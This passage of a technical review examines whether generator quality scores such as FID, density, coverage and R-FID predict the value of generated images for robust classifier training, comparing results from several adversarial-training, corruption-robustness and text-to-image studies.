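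The effect of this filter on FID depends on the generator. It raised BigGAN's FID from 11.07 to 13.78 but lowered VDVAE's from 36.88 to 26.44. In the earlier paper, Rebuffi and colleagues also filtered the DDPM images, which raised the FID from 3.28 to 6.84. Removing unusual images makes a poor generator's output more realistic, but it also removes useful variety from a good generator's output.

The two papers report the same robust accuracy with DDPM images, 60.73% for the smaller network and 63.58% for the larger, although one gives the images' FID as 6.84 and the other as 3.15. The papers probably report the same trained networks, so the matching accuracies don't show that filtering is harmless to robustness.

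Better labels could explain part of the difference. Sehwag and colleagues used the classes that StyleGAN itself supplied. Gowal and colleagues don't make clear where StyleGAN2's labels came from, and a classifier may have provided them. But the two results differ by 4.3 points. In the test with DDPM images, replacing a good labeller with one that was wrong on a quarter of real images lowered the result for the network of similar size by only 2.6 points. To explain the whole difference, StyleGAN's own labels would have to be even worse than the weaker labeller's.

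The mixing ratio is a better candidate. Gowal and colleagues tried a wide range of ratios for every generator and found that the best ratio differed between them. Sehwag and colleagues chose one weight using DDPM images and used it throughout.

BigGAN's images can help or harm a classifier, depending on how many real images accompany them. At the best ratio of real to generated images, they raised robust accuracy by 1.55 points. With no real images, the classifier reached only 43.34%, about 11 points below the baseline. According to Gowal and colleagues, a larger share of real images makes the training data more realistic but leaves less room for new information, so a poor generator needs more real images.

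The studies also differ in the number of generated images (one million versus ten million), and their StyleGAN FIDs differ, so they probably used different StyleGAN models. Training on Sehwag and colleagues' StyleGAN images at several mixing weights would show how much the ratio contributed.

Both groups found the DDPM's images more useful for robust training than StyleGAN's, by 2.6 points in one study and 8.1 in the other, although StyleGAN had the better FID both times. FID's error on this pair is therefore unlikely to be caused by one particular training procedure. For clean accuracy, Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 images helped more than the DDPM's. They raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers by up to 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for the DDPM, 1.27 for BigGAN and nothing for VDVAE. FID ranks these four models in the same order.

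### Easy images

The runs without real images also reveal a fault that is hard to detect from any distance between features. Gowal and colleagues tested each classifier under attack on both real images and new images from its own generator.

| Training images | Robust accuracy on new generated images | Robust accuracy on real test images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | about 64% | 58.43% | 5.74 |
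| BigGAN | about 95% | 43.34% | 51.61 |

The classifier trained on BigGAN images resisted almost every attack on similar images, but more than half of the attacks on real photographs succeeded. Gowal and colleagues suspect that BigGAN's images are easy to classify because they lack variety. Filtering probably contributed, since it kept only the images a classifier was most confident about. Typical, clear-cut images lie far from the boundaries between classes, so a classifier trained on them learns little about where those boundaries should be.

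This difference is the accuracy version of the distribution-shift penalty, and it is much more informative here than FID alone. However, it takes at least as much compute as a direct test because it requires training the robust classifier first.

### Which features decide what is close?

FID, density, coverage and the neighbour measure all depend on a network that turns images into features. If those features don't capture a difference between real and generated images, that difference doesn't affect the score. Replacing the network can also change the result. When Sehwag and colleagues recomputed FID with a network trained on CIFAR-10, they got a worse ranking.

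The neighbour measure shows the same dependence. Gowal and colleagues repeated the measurement with LPIPS, a visual similarity measure that uses features from a different network, VGG. The CutMix figures for LPIPS come from Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Images | Neighbour in training / test set, Inception | Neighbour in training / test set, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.3% / 3.9% | 96.3% / 0.2% |
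| CutMix | 60.3% / 7.4% | 84.0% / 4.5% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% / 14.8% | 11.7% / 9.6% |
| DDPM | 29.3% / 29.2% | 31.2% / 26.4% |

Gowal and colleagues consider the two sets of results similar, and the order of the generators is the same in both. But the results for the DDPM differ. With Inception features, its images are equally close to training and test images, so it shows no sign of memorization. With LPIPS, the training set is ahead by 4.8 points, several times the sampling error. StyleGAN2 seemed to memorize slightly and the DDPM did not, but that comparison depends on the choice of Inception, and there are no LPIPS figures for StyleGAN2.

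### Simple checks that the scores fail

Photographs are so complex that nobody knows what fidelity or diversity score a generator should get. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, avoided this problem by using simple artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. They tested six pairs of scores, each with one for fidelity and one for diversity, and concluded that all current scores of this kind are flawed. They did not test FID.

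Each check changes one thing, such as the mean of a Gaussian or the number of clusters the generator misses, and a program determines whether the score responded correctly. Each score has 30 criteria to meet. Density met 18, more than any other score, and Coverage met 13, tied for the most among the diversity scores.

Several failures bear on the choice of a generator:

- **One large difference among many dimensions.** Real and generated points differed completely in one dimension and had identical distributions in all the others. No score passed. Most of them use Euclidean distance, in which a difference in one dimension disappears among ordinary variation in the rest.
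- **The number of real images.** No score settled down once there were more than 1,000 real points, and many were still changing at around 10,000. Density and coverage values from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.
- **Values without a fixed meaning.** Density is about 1 for identical distributions, but in some high-dimensional tests it rose to around 200 for distributions that didn't match.

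Some failed checks don't matter for robust training. In one, all the scores were poor at distinguishing continuous numbers from the same numbers after fine rounding. A small perturbation could hide that difference, so it should not affect a score for robust training.

Another check uses two cubes that share a fifth of their volume, so the correct score is 0.2. In 64 dimensions, shifting a unit cube by 0.025 in each dimension is enough to reduce the overlap to this level, because 0.975 multiplied by itself 64 times is about 0.2. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, an adversary with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, could move every point of one cube onto the other. The two cubes are therefore almost the same for robust training, and a score of 0.2 would greatly exaggerate their difference.

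Räisä and colleagues discuss two objections to their argument. The first is that artificial distributions are unlike real data, but they answer that a score which fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The second is that an imperfect score can still be useful. They agree, but say that users need to know the flaws and check whether these affect their own case. They advise against using any of the scores to decide whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

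An imperfect score may be good enough for choosing a generator, which requires only a ranking. A score can rank generators correctly even if its values have no clear meaning. Räisä and colleagues list correlation with a quantity that is hard to measure as a legitimate purpose for a score. Robust accuracy after training is such a quantity, but their checks don't test for correlation with it. The failures are a reason to distrust density and coverage until someone has compared them with robust accuracy, but they don't prove that either score would rank generators badly.

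### Changing FID with small perturbations

FID relies on the Inception network, an ordinary classifier trained without adversarial examples. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2022) showed that an attack on this network can change FID almost at will.

To raise FID, they took real photographs and used 100 steps of PGD to push the Inception features of each as far as possible from the original features. To lower it, they started from random noise and adjusted each image until its features resembled those of a real photograph, though the image still looked like noise.

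| Images compared with the real photographs | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs perturbed by up to 0.005 | 142.45 | 3,013.33 |
| Photographs perturbed by up to 0.01 | 473.19 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimized noise | 9.94 | 1.05 |

The perturbations are measured on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about a third of the usual budget of 8/255. People can't see the change, but the perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs have an FID four times that of the blurry Gaussian images. The noise has a lower FID than BigGAN's images in Gowal and colleagues' comparison.

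Each perturbed photograph has the same label as its original and differs from it by at most 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two sets is at most 0.01. By Sehwag and colleagues' theorem, no classifier's average robustness can then differ by more than 0.01 between the sets. FID can therefore be in the hundreds even when the distribution shift is very small for the purposes of robust training.

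These are worst cases, because someone optimized the images against Inception. Ordinary training doesn't optimize a generator to produce such perturbations. The experiment shows that FID can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the random inputs of a StyleGAN2 model trained on photographs of faces. FID was better for a set of faces with obvious defects than for a set of natural-looking ones. This is partly justified, because the natural-looking faces came from a lower truncation setting, which reduces variety, and FID is meant to penalize a lack of variety.

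Alfarra and colleagues' remedy, R-FID, uses the same formula as FID but takes its features from an adversarially trained Inception network. Adversarial training makes features change less when an image changes slightly, so an attacker has less to exploit. They found R-FID more resistant to pixel perturbations than FID and better at distinguishing generated images from real ones.

Like ARC, R-FID uses a network trained against an adversary. ARC trains new networks to tell each generator's images from real ones, while R-FID uses the same network for every generator and so needs far less compute. But R-FID still does not use labels, and exact copies of the training images would get an almost perfect score.

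A score can also resist attack without predicting robust accuracy. Computing R-FID for Sehwag and colleagues' seven generators would test whether it predicts robust accuracy, and would take little compute. If R-FID ranked the generators as well as ARC did, a robust feature network would be enough, and nobody would need to train a new set of discriminators for each generator.

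## Do the same pitfalls appear outside adversarial training?

At least two of these pitfalls also appear outside adversarial training. Images with a poor FID can make a classifier more resistant to blur and noise, and text-to-image models that follow their prompts more closely can be worse sources of training data. There is less evidence on how generated images affect a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of photographs.

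### Blur, noise and repainted images

*Corruption robustness* is a classifier's average accuracy on test images with blur, noise and other everyday damage. Nobody chooses the damage to fool a particular classifier, so accuracy is usually much higher than under adversarial attack. The standard benchmarks apply a fixed set of corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64×64 pixels.

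Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested whether the claim of Wang, Pang and colleagues that a low FID leads to high accuracy holds for this kind of robustness. They kept the generated images the same and changed how many of them they repainted:

1. Take a million EDM images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had released.
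2. Repaint a chosen share of them in the style of a painting, picked at random from a set of 1,000. The strength of the effect also varies at random.
3. Mix the generated images with real ones in a fixed ratio.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the mixture, and measure its accuracy on clean and corrupted test images.

The repainting works on features from VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. For each feature, it replaces the mean and standard deviation over the image c with those of the painting s:

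$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 8, which is one standard deviation above the painting's mean. A second network turns the new features back into an image with the photograph's shapes and the painting's colours and textures.

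FID depends on the same kind of statistics, so repainting should make it much worse. It did on the two CIFAR datasets:

| Share of generated images repainted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, CIFAR-10 | 2.52 | 5.97 | 13.32 | 18.05 | 36.06 | 52.03 |
| FID, CIFAR-100 | 3.32 | 4.53 | 9.55 | 13.06 | 27.46 | 41.12 |
| FID, TinyImageNet | 17.67 | 13.94 | 16.28 | 18.47 | 28.87 | 39.12 |

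On CIFAR-100, with 70% generated images in the training data, clean accuracy was highest when 40% of images were repainted, and corruption robustness was highest at 50%. FID at those settings was three to four times as high as with no repainting. On TinyImageNet, Siedel and colleagues trained on generated images alone. Clean accuracy was highest when they repainted 80% of the images, and robustness was highest when they repainted all of them, although FID was best at 20%.

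This shows that FID can be a bad guide to which training images are useful, but it doesn't compare generators, because every CIFAR image came from the same diffusion model and only the processing afterwards changed. FID penalizes both the generator errors that Wang, Pang and colleagues varied and deliberate repainting, which leaves the shapes, and so the labels, mostly intact.

Real photographs benefit from repainting too, as the next table shows. It gives the best of three runs in each case.

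| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Corrupted, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, TinyImageNet | Corrupted, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 77.43% | 48.84% | 61.95% | 24.61% |
| Real, with repainting | 78.94% | 62.27% | 64.21% | 34.82% |
| Generated images included | 80.26% | 51.96% | 73.37% | 33.74% |
| Generated images included, with repainting | 81.25% | 63.69% | 73.09% | 39.23% |

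On CIFAR-100, repainting raised accuracy on corrupted images by 13.4 points without generated images and by 11.7 points with them. Siedel and colleagues suggest that repainting helps because it covers the generator's unrealistic textures, so the classifier learns from the shapes. If that were the main reason, repainting should help more with generated images than without them, but it helped less on both datasets. However, their best settings for the CIFAR datasets repainted a larger share of the generated images than of the real ones, which fits their explanation.

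Without repainting, the generated images improved corruption robustness on CIFAR-10 much less than they improve adversarial robustness. They raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.2 points, from 71.55% to 72.76%. In experiments by Wang, Pang and colleagues, images from the same diffusion model raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.0 points, though with a different network and training method. A generator's usefulness for one kind of robustness may therefore be a poor predictor of its usefulness for another.

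The gain on TinyImageNet was larger, at about nine points, but the generated images came from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which contains many more photographs than TinyImageNet. Some of the gain may come from the information in those extra photographs.

ARC would probably misjudge the repainted images too. They differ from photographs by much more than a small perturbation can hide, so a robust discriminator should recognize them easily. Siedel and colleagues suggest that coverage might predict usefulness better than FID, but they didn't test this.

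### Newer text-to-image models, worse training images

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, or prompt. If the prompt contains the name of a class, the image comes with a label. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, asked whether progress in these models has made their images better for training. They used thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025:

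1. Choose 200 ImageNet classes and generate 500 images of each, using only the class name as the prompt.
2. Train a ResNet-50 on these 100,000 images, without an adversary.
3. Measure its accuracy on real ImageNet images of the same classes.
4. Measure its accuracy on new images from the same generator.

A classifier trained on 100,000 real photographs of these classes reached 73.0% on the real test images.

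| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
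| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest model gave the best training images and one of the newest gave the worst, but accuracy did not decline as consistently as Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe. The two Turbo models and Flux-schnell are distilled versions that generate an image in only four steps, and each scored 3 to 20 points lower than the model it was distilled from. Without these three, average accuracy was 45.5% for models from 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model and the 2025 figure from two, and the 2024 models differ from each other by up to 20 points.

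The decline also appears in other tasks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained networks on images from five of the generators to find objects and trace their outlines. In both tasks, scores fell with each newer generator. For outlines, the average overlap with the correct region fell from 49.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.6% with Qwen-Image, compared with 75.2% with real photographs.

Generators that scored higher on either of two standard measures, *GenEval* and *CLIPScore*, tended to give lower classifier accuracy on real images. GenEval measures whether an image has the colours, positions and number of objects specified in the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a network that turns both pictures and text into comparable features.

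These scores describe the generators, not the training images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues took the GenEval scores from another paper and computed CLIPScore on images made from detailed captions rather than class names. The result is therefore a warning against choosing a generator by its published prompt-following scores, but it doesn't test FID.

Sampling settings are a plausible cause of the decline. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance weight of 2.0 for every model, based on earlier work that relied partly on older generators. If newer models need a different weight, the comparison would favour the old ones, much as a mixing weight tuned on DDPM images could favour the DDPM. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because newer models follow prompts better and so should produce the requested class more often.

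### What is missing from the images?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues looked for the cause by removing one kind of information at a time from both the real and the generated images. If that information is unrealistic in the generated images, removing it should bring the two classifiers' results closer together.

Converting each image to a depth map, which records only how far away each point is, removed texture. Using a network that sees only 9×9-pixel patches isolated texture, because such a network can't recognize larger shapes. The gap between training on real and generated images was narrower for depth maps than for ordinary images, and wider for small patches. The generators therefore reproduce shapes better than textures.

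They also filtered the images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies contain gradual changes in brightness and colour, while high frequencies contain edges and fine detail. Results on low frequencies were close to those on unfiltered images, but the gap was larger on high frequencies.

Part of this loss of detail happens before a generator creates anything new. Many text-to-image models work on a compressed version of the image and use a variational autoencoder to turn it back into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through three of these autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results, and tested them on unaltered photographs:

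| Training photographs | All frequencies | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through the SDXL autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through the Flux autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Compression alone lowered accuracy on high frequencies by about 14 points. But it can't explain why Flux-dev did so much worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, because their autoencoders lose almost exactly the same amount.

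Lack of variety is a better explanation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed density and coverage from CLIP features of 100,000 images. Accuracy on real images tended to rise with coverage and fall with density. Many of the least useful generators had high density, meaning their images cluster in the most typical regions of the real data. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both scores, so their images lay partly outside the real data. SDXL, for example, tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Newer models often place one object in the centre against a plain or blurred background.

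Density is supposed to measure fidelity, but choosing a generator for its high density would often have meant picking a poor one here. Inception Score similarly favoured BigGAN-deep's least varied images.

The accuracy figures for generated test images support this explanation. A classifier trained on SDXL-Turbo images recognized 99.2% of new SDXL-Turbo images but only 10.3% of real ones. Across the thirteen generators, the rank correlation between accuracy on generated images and accuracy on real ones is about −0.77. Classifiers apparently learn little about real images from generated images that are very easy to classify. Gowal and colleagues saw the same pattern with BigGAN under adversarial attack. The pattern isn't perfect, since Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were the hardest to classify, yet training on them gave only 30.5% accuracy on real images.

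Classifiers trained on real photographs also recognized the generated images fairly well. So most individual images show their class clearly, and the problem is mainly with the set as a whole.

Coverage doesn't always identify the best generator, however. Tronchin, Löfstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Mode*, trained 22 kinds of GAN on medical images and saved each at five points in training, which gave 110 generators. They then trained a ResNet-18 on images from each one. For chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, the generator that gave the best classifier had lower density and coverage than the average generator:

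| Generator, chest X-rays | Score on real X-rays | FID | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 110 | 0.854 | 2.60 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Average of 110 | 0.652 | 6.02 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The classifier's score is a geometric mean that accounts for unequal class sizes, and higher is better. FID gave the best generator the best score here, and all three measures did so on two other medical datasets. Tronchin and colleagues chose the best generator by its result on the test images, so some of its lead may be due to chance. Their comparison, like the text-to-image one, involved no adversary.

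### Detailed captions restore some of the variety

A prompt that gives only a class name leaves the rest of the picture unspecified. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with longer prompts. They used the language model GPT-4.1-nano to describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, including its background and all visible objects. Each prompt was the class name followed by one of these descriptions.

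Captions raised accuracy on real images, and newer models did improve on older ones when captions were used. Qwen-Image, the worst generator with class names alone, was among those that did well with captions. Coverage rose and density fell, especially for the models that had done badly before. The paper's introduction describes the captioned images as high in density and low in coverage, but its measurements show the opposite change.

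The gain depended on having many different captions. In another test, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each. Additional images from the models that rely most on captions then helped less. A model that follows its prompt closely seems to produce similar images from the same prompt, so the variety has to come from the prompts.

Captions barely improved results for the texture classifier or on high frequencies, but they still helped the newer models. Poor texture is therefore probably not the main reason those models did badly with class names, though it may explain why generated images remain worse than real ones even with captions.

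The captions also contain information from the real photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues call this a best case, because someone generating images to replace a missing dataset would have no photographs to caption. The objection matters less for robust training, which usually adds generated images to an existing set of real ones.

These results all measure clean accuracy. It is unknown whether the thirteen generators would rank the same way after adversarial training. An adversary can overwrite faint detail within its perturbation limit, so a robust classifier can't rely much on such detail. Errors in fine texture might therefore do less harm than in ordinary training, which could change the ranking. A lack of variety would probably still matter, since a classifier can't learn to resist attacks on kinds of image it has never seen.

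### Other kinds of photograph

A *natural distribution shift* occurs when the test images come from a different source than the training images, without any attack or artificial damage. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, trained classifiers on 1.3 million real ImageNet images, on 1.3 million images from Stable Diffusion, and on both sets together. They tested the classifiers on four shifted datasets: ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions), ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions), and ImageNet-V2 (a newer collection similar to the original ImageNet).

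They measured both accuracy and *effective robustness*, which is how much better a classifier does on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would predict. Suppose classifiers with 50% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 20% on drawings, and those with 75% usually score 40%. A classifier that scores 50% on ImageNet and 30% on drawings has an effective robustness of 10 points. One that scores 75% and 40% has none, although it recognizes more drawings.

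Bansal and Grover found that training on generated images alone gave high effective robustness on all the shifted datasets but low accuracy, and that combining real and generated images gave a better balance. Which training set looks best therefore depends on the measure, so anyone proposing a score for generators would have to specify which measure it is meant to predict.

Bansal and Grover also computed FID between each training set and each shifted dataset, averaged over the classes. This is more relevant here than the usual FID, because a generator that perfectly reproduced ImageNet would have an excellent FID to ImageNet but add no drawings. But they used only one generator, so their experiment can't show whether FID to the shifted images would rank several generators correctly.

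Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, compared models trained only on generated images with nine strong models trained on real ones. The comparison covered supervised models, self-supervised models (which learn without class labels) and multi-modal models (which learn from images and text together). The self-supervised and multi-modal models trained on generated images did about as well as their real-data counterparts on several measures, including reliance on object shape and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. But all the models trained on generated images were much more vulnerable to adversarial attacks and common corruptions.

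That result is consistent with the DDPM's success on CIFAR-10, because Sehwag and colleagues trained their classifiers against an adversary. Generated images can improve adversarial training even if they don't make a classifier robust by themselves.

No study appears to have ranked several generators by a score and checked the ranking against accuracy under natural distribution shift, so it is unknown whether FID, coverage or ARC would predict which generator helps most.

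### Purification and graphs

A diffusion model can also defend a classifier by cleaning each attacked image before classification. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found no consistent relationship between robustness and the FID of the cleaned images. They found that robustness rose with how strongly the cleaning shrinks differences between nearby images when its random noise is held fixed.

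Closeness to the clean data and robustness did go together in a study of graphs, where the attacker changes the connections between items such as scientific papers. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a generator of labelled items and connections that came closer to the clean graph than rival methods on two Fréchet distances and also gave higher accuracy under attack. On the Cora citation graph, for example, its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 59.4% for the next best method.
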